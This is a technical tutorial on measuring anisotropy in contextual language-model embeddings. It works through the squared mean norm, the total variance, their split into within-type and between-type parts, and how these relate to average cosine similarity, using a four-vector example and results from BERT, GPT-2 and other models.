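# Measuring anisotropy in language-model embeddings with the mean norm and total variance

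## Contextual embeddings and the two meanings of anisotropy

A language model turns text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and computes everything else from them. Each vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. In most of the models that researchers have measured, the points lie to one side of the origin, where every number is zero, rather than being spread evenly around it. This is usually called anisotropy, which means that something differs from one direction to another. Two numbers summarise how the points are arranged. The squared length of the average vector grows as the points move off to one side, and the total variance grows as they scatter around their average. Interpreting these numbers takes some care because researchers use the word anisotropy for two different things.

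### From a token to a contextual embedding

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives two example sentences. The first describes a panda dog running along a road, and the second reads "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back." Both contain the same token type, the vocabulary entry "dog", but each contains a separate occurrence of it.

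Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave every type one fixed vector, called a static embedding, so both occurrences of "dog" had the same vector. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also starts by looking up one vector per type, and usually adds a term for the token's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. From the first layer on, the two "dog" vectors differ because their neighbours differ. A contextual embedding is the vector a model holds for one occurrence of a token at a given layer.

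Much of this research uses two older models, BERT and GPT-2, whose small versions have 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Each occurrence of "dog" therefore has 13 vectors, one for the input and one for each layer. BERT's attention covers the words on both sides of a word, while GPT-2's covers only the words before it, so in GPT-2 the only context that affects the vector for the dog with the bacon is the word "A".

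Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. They prefer this name to "embedding" because the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens. Most papers on anisotropy still call the same vector an "embedding", and researchers who study the inside of models often call it an "activation".

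### Layer normalization and where it sits

Repeated addition can make vectors very long. Layer normalization, the subject of *Layer Normalization* (2016), keeps their scale in check. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write it, for a vector v with d elements, as

LayerNorm(v) = γ (v − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d elements of v. The model learns γ, which rescales each coordinate, and β, which shifts it. Without γ and β, the input v = (1, 2, 3), whose elements have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82, becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The elements of this output sum to zero, and its squared length is 3, the number of dimensions. For any input whose elements are not all equal, the output before γ and β are applied also sums to zero and has squared length d, so all such outputs are the same distance from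 the origin.

Layer normalization computes μ over the elements of one vector, never over different vectors, so it does not centre the collection as a whole. The vector (10, 20, 30) also comes out as (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the average of the two outputs is that same vector, as far from the origin as either output. A model can therefore normalize every embedding it produces and still have all of them on one side of the origin. The shift β can move them further from the origin, since it adds the same amount to every vector.

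Designers have put this operation in two main places. If f stands for the attention part or the feed-forward part of a layer, one step of the computation is

Post-LN: new x = LayerNorm(x + f(x))

Pre-LN: new x = x + f(LayerNorm(x))

BERT is a Post-LN model and GPT-2 is a Pre-LN model, which affects the lengths of their embeddings. An embedding taken from the end of a Post-LN layer has just been normalized, so its length can vary only within limits. An embedding from the end of a Pre-LN layer is an unnormalized running sum, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that such vectors can grow exponentially over the layers. Describing the residual stream as a plain sum also fits Pre-LN models better, since a Post-LN model rescales the sum at every step.

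The Post-LN design came first. Xiong and colleagues proved that it produces large gradients (the values used to update each parameter) near the output at the start of training. This is why Post-LN models need a warm-up period at a low learning rate, which Pre-LN models can do without. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes Pre-LN as the current standard. Some recent models normalize both the input and the output of f, a variant that *Peri-LN* (2025) named. The sum still accumulates, but normalizing the output controls the size of each contribution.

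### A round cloud and a cigar

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching elements, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. The norm ‖x‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of x·x. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The covariance matrix has the variances of all d coordinates on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together.

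Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings at the origin, so adding the same vector to every embedding changes it but leaves the variances and covariances unchanged.

A round cloud of points in a plane can be anisotropic because of a mean offset, which means that its average vector lies far from the origin. For example, a cloud might be centred 10 units to the right of the origin, with a variance of 1 both horizontally and vertically. From the origin, every point then lies in nearly the same direction, and randomly chosen pairs have an average cosine of about 0.99. The cloud still has no long axis, because its spread is the same in every direction.

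Anisotropy can also mean unequal variance, where most of the spread runs along a few directions. An example is a cigar-shaped cloud of points centered on the origin, with a variance of 100 along its length and 1 across it. Two random points tend to lie either at the same end, with a cosine near 1, or at opposite ends, with a cosine near −1, and the average cosine is zero.

Centring, which means subtracting the average vector from every embedding, moves the round cloud so that it surrounds the origin, but leaves the cigar unchanged because the cigar is already centred there. A real set of embeddings can have both properties, forming a cigar whose centre is away from the origin.

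The picture is partly misleading because the cloud's distance from the origin only matters relative to its spread, and spread adds up over dimensions. If the round cloud has 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each and its centre still 10 units from the origin, the average cosine drops from 0.99 to about 0.12 because the points now scatter in hundreds of other directions too. A researcher therefore learns little from the length of the average vector without also knowing the total variance.

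### One word for both

Ethayarajh calls embeddings isotropic when their directions are uniformly distributed, and describes anisotropic embeddings as occupying a "narrow cone". The test is the average cosine similarity between randomly paired embeddings, which is zero for isotropic embeddings and close to 1 for an extremely narrow cone. This average detects a mean offset, and it is the most common measure of anisotropy in the field according to *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023).

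Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, use a different definition, in which isotropy is "strictly a property of the covariance matrix". A cloud is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever its mean is. By that definition, the average cosine is a poor measure of isotropy. Rudman and colleagues drew points from centred two-dimensional clouds with a variance of 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other, and the average cosine rated all three as perfectly isotropic. They also point out that centring drives the average cosine towards zero whatever the shape of the cloud. Their own score, IsoScore, does not depend on the mean and runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball.

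Rudman and colleagues conclude that the average cosine does not measure isotropy, which is right given their definition. The cosine results still reflect a large offset in the embeddings, since Rudman and colleagues themselves found that the average GPT-2 embedding has coordinates ranging from about −32 to 198. Ethayarajh's definition also has a problem, because the average cosine can be zero even when the embeddings are not uniform in direction, as in a cigar-shaped cloud centred on the origin.

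Later papers often conflate the two meanings. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, define anisotropy as a narrow cone "with variance concentrated in a few dimensions". Their own measurements show that embeddings can form a narrow cone without having their variance concentrated this way. Meta's English-centred OPT-6.7B and Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99. But at the layer where each model's languages overlap most, accounting for 98% of the variance takes 2 directions in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, likewise introduce anisotropy as a narrow cone and then link it to concentration along a few dominant directions.

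Many disagreements over whether a model is anisotropic, or whether some treatment has removed the anisotropy, start because two groups use the same name for different properties. Reporting a separate measure for each property avoids this confusion. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) does this by reporting the average cosine and IsoScore side by side for every layer.

### Why the origin matters for interpretability

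Interpretability researchers study a model's internal vectors to work out what it computes, and several of their tools, including cosine similarity, depend on where the origin lies relative to the cloud of vectors. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of candidate features. To judge whether such a dictionary is stable, researchers compare the entries from separate training runs by cosine. In layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open model, the centres of clusters of activations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. A method that keeps its dictionary entries close to the average activation therefore scores higher on stability because of the offset alone, whether or not it has learned anything useful. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics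 and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, cite anisotropy among their reasons for computing every metric after centring.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as part of speech, from an embedding x by computing w·x + b. Adding the same vector c to every embedding changes every score by w·c. If the probe includes the constant b, it can absorb this change, so the shift need not affect the probe's predictions.

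The same goes for steering vectors, which researchers compute from a model's activations and add back to push its output towards some style or topic. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) observes that activations are offset from the origin in a consistent direction. A vector made only by averaging activations over texts with the desired quality may therefore be largely this offset, which texts of every kind share. If the vector is instead the difference between two averages, say over polite and rude texts, any constant offset cancels and centring changes nothing, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes.

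### From word vectors to mean and variance

Static word vectors showed this lopsidedness before transformer models existed. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that vectors from the algorithm behind word2vec lie in a narrow cone and nearly all point towards their mean, while GloVe vectors trained on the same text do not. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, distinguished the two properties. The static vectors they tested had a non-zero mean and were still far from isotropic after they subtracted it. Ethayarajh (2019) studied contextual embeddings and found cones in almost every layer. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in their COLING 2025 paper *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, computed the squared length of the average vector and the total variance instead of sampling cosines. They did this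 for each token type and for all tokens together, using some 12 million embeddings per model from versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained relative of BERT) and GPT-2. When they call an embedding space more anisotropic, they mean that its average vector lies further from the origin.

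## Defining the statistics and relating them to cosine similarity

Four vectors can illustrate the mean norm and the total variance. Suppose a model produces two-dimensional embeddings, and a text contains two token types, a and b, each occurring twice. The embeddings of type a are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and those of type b are (2, 1) and (2, −1). All four lie to the right of the origin, with type a farther from it. The two occurrences of each type differ only in their second coordinate.

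### Splitting the average squared length

Let X be a set of n embeddings x₁, …, x_n, and let m be their average vector, (1/n) Σ x_i, where Σ stands for a sum over the whole set. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira describe the set with three numbers:

Q(X) = (1/n) Σ ‖x_i‖² (mean squared norm)

M(X) = ‖m‖² (squared mean norm)

V(X) = (1/n) Σ ‖x_i − m‖² (total variance)

Q is the average of the vectors' squared lengths. M is the squared length of their average, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out in M but not in Q.

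In the example, the squared lengths are 17, 17, 5 and 5, so Q = 44/4 = 11. The average vector is (3, 0), so M = 9. Every embedding differs from (3, 0) by 1 in each coordinate, which is a squared distance of 2, so V = 2. The last two numbers add up to the first, and this is true of any set of vectors:

Q = M + V

To prove it, expand the squared distance from the average:

‖x_i − m‖² = ‖x_i‖² − 2 x_i·m + ‖m‖²

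We now average each term over the set. The left side becomes V and the first term on the right becomes Q. The middle term becomes −2 m·m, or −2M, because the average of the x_i is m. The last term stays M. So V = Q − 2M + M = Q − M.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira point out that this is the textbook formula for variance, summed over coordinates. It applies to the set as a whole and not to each vector. The embedding (4, 1) is the average (3, 0) plus a deviation of (1, 1), but its squared length is 17 rather than 9 + 2, because the deviation points partly in the direction of the average. For (2, 1), the deviation is (−1, 1), which points partly the other way, and the squared length is 5. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so these differences cancel over the full set.

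V here has n in the denominator. Statistical software often uses n − 1, which would give 2.67 in the example and break the identity. The difference is negligible with millions of embeddings, but for a token type with ten occurrences, using n − 1 makes V 11% larger.

V is also the sum of the coordinate variances, here 1 + 1. It equals half the average squared distance between two embeddings drawn at random, since expanding ‖x − y‖² and averaging gives 2Q − 2M. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves these distances unchanged, so it changes M and Q but not V.

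### The mean share

The mean share is M/Q, the fraction of the average squared length that the average vector accounts for. In the example it is 9/11, or about 0.818. It is 0 when the average vector is zero and 1 when all the embeddings are identical.

The mean share is also the fraction of the average squared length that a single constant vector can reproduce. If we replace every embedding with the same vector c, the average squared error is V + ‖m − c‖², which is smallest when c = m, where it equals V.

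The round cloud described earlier has M = 100. Its V is 2 in two dimensions and 768 in 768 dimensions, so its mean share falls from 0.98 to 0.12, much as its average cosine did. The cigar-shaped cloud centred on the origin has a mean share of 0 whatever its length.

Raw values of M and V are hard to compare between models because embeddings have no common unit. Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by 10 would raise an M of 9 to 900 and a V of 2 to 200, but would not change M/Q or any of the angles. Real models differ in scale for reasons unrelated to anisotropy. Before applying the learned γ and β, layer normalization gives vectors a squared length of 768 in the smaller BERT model and 1,024 in the larger one. GPT-2's residual stream has no such limit, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira had to plot its values on a separate axis.

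Scale can even reverse a conclusion about a single model. In GPT-2, V grows from layer to layer until the last one, but M grows faster, so V/Q falls. The embeddings become less spread out relative to their distance from the origin, although V alone would suggest that they are spreading out.

The mean share M/Q stays the same if all coordinates are scaled by the same factor or the whole cloud rotates about the origin, but it can change if some coordinates are stretched more than others. Tripling the second coordinate in the example leaves M at 9 and raises Q to 19, so the mean share drops to 0.47. The learned factors γ in layer normalization also stretch coordinates unequally, so applying them can change the mean share.

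Some papers report the square root of the mean share instead. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the average vector through training with a ratio R, which is the vector's length divided by the square root of Q, so R² is M/Q. In the example, R is 0.905. The square root of a fraction between 0 and 1 is larger than the fraction, so an R of 0.7 means that the average vector accounts for just under half of the average squared length.

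### Splitting the variance by token type

The total variance mixes two kinds of difference. Embeddings differ because they belong to different token types, and they differ because the same type occurs in different contexts. To separate the two, let X_t be the embeddings of type t, n_t their number, m_t their average vector and p_t = n_t/n the share of all embeddings that belong to type t. Then

V_W = Σ p_t V(X_t)

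V_B = Σ p_t ‖m_t − m‖²

where the sums run over token types. V_W is the average variance within a type, and V_B is the variance of the type averages around the overall average. Both give a type weight in proportion to its frequency.

In the example, the average of type a is (4, 0) and that of type b is (2, 0). Each embedding is 1 away from the average of its type, so V_W = 1. Each type average is 1 away from (3, 0), so V_B = 1. Together they make up the total variance:

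V = V_W + V_B

The proof repeats the earlier one a level down. For an embedding x of type t, write x − m as (x − m_t) + (m_t − m). Its squared length is

‖x − m‖² = ‖x − m_t‖² + 2 (x − m_t)·(m_t − m) + ‖m_t − m‖²

Within one type, m_t − m is constant and x − m_t averages to zero, so the middle term averages to zero as well. What remains for type t is V(X_t) + ‖m_t − m‖². Weighting by p_t and summing over types gives V_W + V_B. The full split is then

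Q = M + V_W + V_B

or 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 in the example. In terms of replacing embeddings with fixed vectors, a single constant vector reproduces 9/11 of the average squared length. Using one constant vector per token type reproduces another 1/11, and the last 1/11 depends on the occurrence. For static embeddings such as word2vec, V_W is zero by construction. In a transformer it includes the effect of a token's position in the text as well as the effect of its neighbours.

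The same identity also appears in clustering. Zhao and Karypis (2001), in *Criterion Functions for Document Clustering*, compared rules for sorting documents into groups and noted that making the groups as tight as possible is the same as spreading their centres as far apart as possible, because the two quantities have a fixed sum. A clustering algorithm can change the groups, whereas here the vocabulary fixes them in advance.

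Because types are weighted by frequency, the results depend on the text as well as the model. Suppose type a occurs six times instead of two, three times with each of its vectors. The average vector moves to (3.5, 0), V_B falls to 0.75 and the mean share rises from 0.818 to 0.875, even though the model still produces the same four vectors.

### From dot products to cosines

M has a second meaning, which connects it to the average cosine. The squared length of m is m·m, and writing out both copies of m as sums gives

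M = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j

So M is the average dot product over all ordered pairs of embeddings, including each embedding paired with itself. The example has 16 ordered pairs, and their dot products add up to 144, so M = 144/16 = 9.

This saves a lot of computation. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's BERT data contain about 12.4 million embeddings, which form about 77 trillion distinct pairs, but computing M requires only the sum of the embeddings. Ethayarajh worked from samples of 1,000. The shortcut works because the dot product of two sums equals the sum of all the separate dot products. Stanford NLP's *Group average agglomerative clustering*, a textbook page on merging groups of documents, notes that the shortcut does not work for other similarity measures.

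It does carry over to cosine similarity once every vector has length 1, because the cosine of two such vectors is their dot product. Dividing each embedding by its own norm changes the statistics as follows:

Q = 1

V = 1 − M

M = the average cosine over all ordered pairs, self-pairs included

Researchers normally leave out the self-pairs, whose cosine is always 1. The cosines of all n² ordered pairs add up to n²M, and n of that comes from self-pairs. Removing them leaves n² − n pairs, so

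average cosine of distinct pairs = (n²M − n)/(n² − n) = (nM − 1)/(n − 1)

In the example, scaling the vectors to length 1 gives M = 0.8692, so the mean pairwise cosine is (4 × 0.8692 − 1)/3 = 0.826. Averaging the six cosines directly gives the same result. The cosines are 0.88 for the pair within type a, 0.60 for the pair within type b, and 0.98, 0.98, 0.76 and 0.76 for the pairs across types.

| | Original vectors | Scaled to length 1 |
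|---|---|---|
| Q | 11 | 1 |
| M | 9 | 0.869 |
| V | 2 | 0.131 |
| V_W | 1 | 0.129 |
| V_B | 1 | 0.0014 |
| M/Q | 0.818 | 0.869 |

Leaving out the self-pairs lowers the average by (1 − M)/(n − 1). This hardly matters for a whole layer. *The Shape of Learning* (2023), which defines the average cosine over distinct pairs, processes embeddings in batches of at least 4,096, where the difference is below 0.00025. The difference can reach 0.25 for a token type with five occurrences. Five vectors at right angles to one another have M = 0.2, although every distinct pair has a cosine of zero. Stanford NLP leaves out self-pairs because including them makes small groups look more coherent than they are.

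Because M cannot be negative, the formula also implies that the average cosine of distinct pairs is at least −1/(n − 1). In a set of thousands of embeddings, this average must lie between almost exactly 0 and 1.

### When the embeddings differ in length

Without scaling, each dot product is a cosine multiplied by two lengths:

M = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ cos(x_i, x_j)

A pair of long vectors therefore counts for more than a pair of short ones. To turn this sum into a proper weighted average, one has to divide by the average weight, which is L², the square of the average length L. M/L² is thus the average cosine with each pair weighted by the product of its lengths, self-pairs included. The mean share divides by Q instead, so

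M/Q = (M/L²) × (L²/Q)

Q − L² is the variance of the embedding lengths, so the factor L²/Q is 1 if all the lengths are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The mean share is the length-weighted average cosine, self-pairs included, multiplied by this factor, so it equals the unweighted average when all the lengths are equal.

In the example, L is 3.18 and the length-weighted average cosine is 0.890. This is higher than the unweighted average of 0.869 because the longer vectors, those of type a, are also closer to each other in direction. The factor L²/Q is 0.919, so the mean share is 0.890 × 0.919 = 0.818. This is close to the distinct-pair average of 0.826 partly by luck, since self-pairs and length weighting raise the mean share and the variation in length lowers it by about as much.

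A few very long vectors can make the measures give very different values. In a set of 999 copies of the vector (1, 0) and a single vector (0, 1000), nearly all pairs point the same way, and the average cosine is 0.998. The length-weighted average is 0.50. The mean share is only 0.002, because the long vector raises the average squared length to about 1,001, while the squared length of the average vector is about 2. A low mean share can therefore mean that the directions are well spread or that a few embeddings are very long.

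The measures are close in many real sets of embeddings. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) studied three models trained on code and represented each program by the average of its token embeddings. For every layer, they computed the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs and a "mean-norm ratio", which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. The square of this ratio is M/L², so it should be close to the average cosine unless length and direction are related.

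The average cosine was close to the squared mean-norm ratio in all three models. For StarEncoder, both ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the layers. For CodeLlama, the average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 and the squared ratio from 0.72 to 0.98. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the ranges were 0.84 to 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.94. The two measures are nearly the same, so their agreement is not independent evidence of anisotropy, although Diera and colleagues describe them as complementary.

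For vectors of length 1, the square root of M is called the mean resultant length in directional statistics. Researchers who compare word meanings compute it for one word at a time. *Contextualized Word Vector-based Methods for Discovering Semantic Differences* (2023) uses it to judge how concentrated a word's meanings are in a collection of texts, and *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) uses it to test whether one word has a broader meaning than another. In the example, it is 0.970 for type a and 0.894 for type b. The raw variance V(X_t) is 1 for both types, but type b is nearer the origin, so the same spread covers a wider angle.

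These ratios are easy to mistake for one another. For the full set of four vectors they come to:

| Measure | Formula | Value | Value squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (Cao and colleagues) | √M / √Q | 0.905 | 0.818 |
| Mean-norm ratio (Diera and colleagues) | √M / L | 0.944 | 0.890 |
| Mean resultant length | √M after scaling to length 1 | 0.932 | 0.869 |

Centring embeddings makes M zero, and with it the length-weighted average cosine, but the ordinary average cosine may not be zero. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* makes the common claim that the ordinary average is 0 for any data with a mean of zero, whatever the distribution. This follows only if long and short vectors are spread over directions in the same way, as they are in a symmetric cloud. Suppose a quarter of the embeddings in a large set are at (3, 0) and the rest at (−1, 0). Their mean is zero, but their average cosine is 0.25,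 because most vectors point the same way and the few pointing the opposite way balance them only by being longer.

### Same-token similarity and the variance between types

Because M is an average dot product, M(X_t) is the average dot product between two occurrences of the same token type. Averaging it over types, weighted by frequency, gives the similarity to expect after picking a random occurrence in the text and then a random occurrence of the same type. This average has a simple relation to the other statistics. Expanding the definition of V_B gives

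V_B = Σ p_t ‖m_t‖² − 2 m·(Σ p_t m_t) + ‖m‖²

The weighted sum of the type averages is the overall average m, so the last two terms combine to −‖m‖². Moving that to the other side gives

Σ p_t M(X_t) = M(X) + V_B

In the example, M(X_a) is 16 and M(X_b) is 4. Their average is 10, which is 9 + 1. So V_B is how much the average dot product of same-token pairs exceeds that of random pairs.

Ethayarajh measured almost the same thing with cosines. The self-similarity of a word is the average cosine between the embeddings of its distinct occurrences. If a model's embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, it is high for every word, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen occurrences. The resulting adjusted self-similarity measures how much more alike two occurrences of a word are, on average, than two randomly chosen tokens.

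If all embeddings have the same length, dividing a dot product by Q turns it into a cosine. Dividing the last equation by Q therefore shows that the average self-similarity is (M + V_B)/Q, or 1 − V_W/Q, before adjustment and V_B/Q after it. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira describe their results as consistent with Ethayarajh's. The connection is stronger under the right conditions, where both papers measure the same quantity.

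Equal length is the condition that matters most. In the example, V_B/Q is 1/11, or 0.091, but after the vectors are scaled to length 1, V_B is only 0.0014. The averages of types a and b point in the same direction and differ only in distance from the origin, so the original V_B reflects a difference in length, which cosine similarity ignores. BERT comes close to meeting the condition because it normalizes each layer's output. GPT-2 does not, so its embeddings need scaling to length 1 before V_B can stand in for a difference in cosines.

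The averages must also use the same weights. V_B weights each type in proportion to its frequency, so common words such as "the" and "of" influence it heavily. Ethayarajh reports the average self-similarity of uniformly sampled words. If that sampling gives a rare word the same chance as a common one, the average can differ from V_B/Q even when every vector has length 1.

M(X_t) also differs from self-similarity because it includes self-pairs, in which a vector is compared with itself. For vectors of length 1, excluding self-pairs lowers a type's value by V(X_t)/(n_t − 1). Weighting types by frequency makes this effect negligible in a large text, because types with few occurrences get little weight. In Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's BERT data, which has 24,149 token types, the weighted average changes by less than 0.004. The effect can be much larger if every type counts equally, and Ethayarajh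 included words with as few as five contexts.

Including self-pairs changes even the sign of the adjusted self-similarity in the four-vector example, where each type has only two occurrences. Without self-pairs, the average self-similarity is 0.741 and the average cosine of all distinct pairs is 0.826, so the adjusted self-similarity is −0.084.

In a large text, the frequency-weighted average of adjusted self-similarity cannot be clearly negative. V_B is an average of squared distances, so it is never below zero, and same-token pairs must be at least as similar on average as random pairs, apart from the small correction for self-pairs. A clearly negative value for a whole layer therefore points to the weights, the sampling or words with very few occurrences. A single word can have a negative value if its contexts pull its embeddings unusually far apart. Ethayarajh uses such a case to explain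 the adjustment, imagining a model in which random words have an average cosine of 0.99 and a particular word has a self-similarity of 0.95.

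## Choosing the embeddings and computing the statistics

The worked example started from four given vectors. With a real model, a researcher first has to choose a text, which of its tokens to include and how to weight them, and where in the model to read the vectors. Each choice can change M and V even though the model stays the same.

### The text

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. To save computation, they drew 1% of its sentences at random and kept those with fewer than 64 words, leaving 739,106 sentences. BERT's tokenizer split these into 12,384,011 tokens of 24,149 types. The tokenizer that GPT-2 and RoBERTa share split them into 12,238,028 tokens of about 24,700 types.

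Word frequencies in fiction differ from those in other kinds of text. In the BERT data, "winked" occurs 229 times and "immigration" 17 times, but "immigration" would probably be the more frequent of the two in newspapers. Since frequent types count for more in M, V_W and V_B, a result from novels may not hold for news or computer code. Ethayarajh used sentences from the SemEval competitions on sentence similarity because the same words recur there in different contexts. Those sentences are suitable for studying how context changes a word's embedding, while a random sample of running text better represents a model's typical embeddings.

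Both papers gave the models single sentences. The BookCorpus sentences average about 17 tokens, so a typical token in GPT-2 has about eight tokens before it. In a long document it would have hundreds or thousands, and the richer context could change V_W.

Repeated text also distorts the statistics. A copyright notice that appears in a thousand books contributes the same vectors a thousand times, which lowers V for its token types. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how many dimensions embeddings occupy locally, removes duplicates from its sampled sequences before sampling token vectors.

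### Equal weight for occurrences or for types

A plain average over all embeddings gives every occurrence the same weight, so a common type counts for more than a rare one. One can instead average the type averages m_t with equal weights. In the four-vector example, that average would stay at (3, 0) even if type a occurred three times as often. The identities Q = M + V and V = V_W + V_B hold for either choice, as long as every term uses the same weights p_t.

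The difference is large because word frequencies are very uneven. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) report in *Zipfian Whitening* that "the" makes up about 5.9% of the words in very large English corpora, over a million times the share of "isotropy". When they gave every distinct word equal weight, they drew mostly rare words such as "rubato", "skookum" and "hexahedron", whereas drawing from running text gave words such as "of", "were" and "the".

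Yokoi and colleagues argue for weighting by frequency, and they tested this by centring embeddings with and without the weighting. The scores below come from STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Higher scores are better.

| Embeddings | Not centred | Centred, equal weight per type | Centred, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (static) | 46.17 | 45.17 | 52.25 |
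| word2vec (static) | 56.98 | 55.85 | 58.84 |
| BERT-base | 63.75 | 64.04 | 64.82 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.75 | 60.34 | 61.30 |

Frequency weighting scored higher in every comparison, although by at most one point for the contextual models. With static vectors, the weighting also determined whether the mean offset was informative. Yokoi and colleagues measured the offset as one minus the mean-norm ratio. Across original and post-processed static embeddings, its rank correlation with the STS-B score was 0.62 with frequency weights and −0.22 with equal weights per type. They also got better scores when they took the frequencies from the evaluation text, which is a reason to measure embeddings on the kind of text the conclusions are about.

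Weighting types equally makes sense when the question concerns the vocabulary. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) looks for tokens that behave oddly in text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It embeds each vocabulary entry as a one-token text and averages the cosines, which gives 0.26 for gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and 0.85 for KaLM-v1.5. But with one vector per type, V_W is zero by construction, so the method cannot measure how much context matters.

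### Leaving out very rare and very common types

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira limited their regressions to types that occur between 10 and 100,000 times, to reduce the influence of extreme values. They call the range ad hoc and did not examine its effect in detail. Ethayarajh required only that a type appear in at least five different contexts.

A lower limit on occurrences per type is well justified statistically, since M and V are biased when computed from only a handful of occurrences. The upper limit is harder to defend for whole-layer statistics, because it removes few types but a large share of the occurrences. At the frequency Yokoi and colleagues give, "the" alone would occur about 700,000 times in 12 million tokens. The captions of Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's layer-by-layer plots give the same range as the regressions, although their text describes the values as covering all embeddings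 in the dataset. Anyone repeating the measurement should compute the whole-layer values with and without the upper limit.

### Tokens or whole words

Tokenizers split uncommon words into several tokens. Researchers who want one vector per word often average the vectors of its tokens. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that doing this with BERT created an artefact in which words with the same number of tokens clustered in the plots, and Q, M and V all fell as the number of tokens rose.

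Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. Suppose a word has k tokens, whose vectors all have squared length Q, and c is the average dot product between two of them. The squared length of their average is

c + (Q − c)/k

With Q = 480 and c = 240, the squared length is 480 for a one-token word, 360 for a two-token word and 300 for a four-token word. M also falls, because the word's average vector is an average of k token averages. V falls too, because the deviations of the k tokens partly cancel.

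Rare words usually have more tokens, so the artefact makes their M and V appear small even when their meaning and use are not the cause. The artefact was strongest in the early layers and faded in the deeper ones. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira therefore treated every token separately. To study whole words, researchers could compare only words with the same number of tokens, or use the vector of each word's last token.

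BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for "ing" as a free-standing token and as the continuation of a word. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira merged such pairs into one type. If the two entries have different averages, merging them moves some variance from V_B to V_W but leaves the total V unchanged.

### Layer, normalization and special tokens

A measurement from one layer doesn't describe the whole model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in Meta's Llama models, the average cosine jumps at the second layer and then falls, so a measurement at the second layer would differ greatly from one at a middle layer.

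In a Pre-LN model such as GPT-2, a researcher can use either the raw running sum (the residual stream) or the normalized vector that the next attention or feed-forward part receives. Raw vectors suit work on the residual stream itself, such as adding steering vectors. Normalized vectors are better for studying the input to the next part of the model, and normalizing keeps a few very long vectors from dominating Q.

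Software can mix normalized and unnormalized vectors without warning. Hugging Face's transformers library, which Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used, applies GPT-2's final normalization to the last set of vectors it returns, but not to the earlier sets. The last layer is therefore on a different scale from the layers before it, and a sudden change in the statistics there may come from the normalization alone.

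Most tokenizers can also add special tokens, which mark the start or end of an input and correspond to no word. Including them makes the statistics describe everything the model computes rather than only the text. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's counts include them. With two per sentence, they make up about 12% of the embeddings, whereas in inputs of 512 tokens they would make up 0.4%. The upper frequency limit then removes them, because each special token occurs at least 739,106 times. The first position needs a separate check even without a special token, since some models give the first token, whatever it is, a vector long enough to dominate both M and Q.

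### One vector for a whole text

Studies of sentences or documents need one vector per text, and how that vector is obtained can matter more than the model. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) gives an extreme example using Mamba, which is not a transformer. Instead of attention, Mamba uses a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Wagh and Singh compared ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The average cosine between the sentences was 0.9999 when they used the model's final states as the vectors, and 0.453 when they used its outputs averaged over all tokens.

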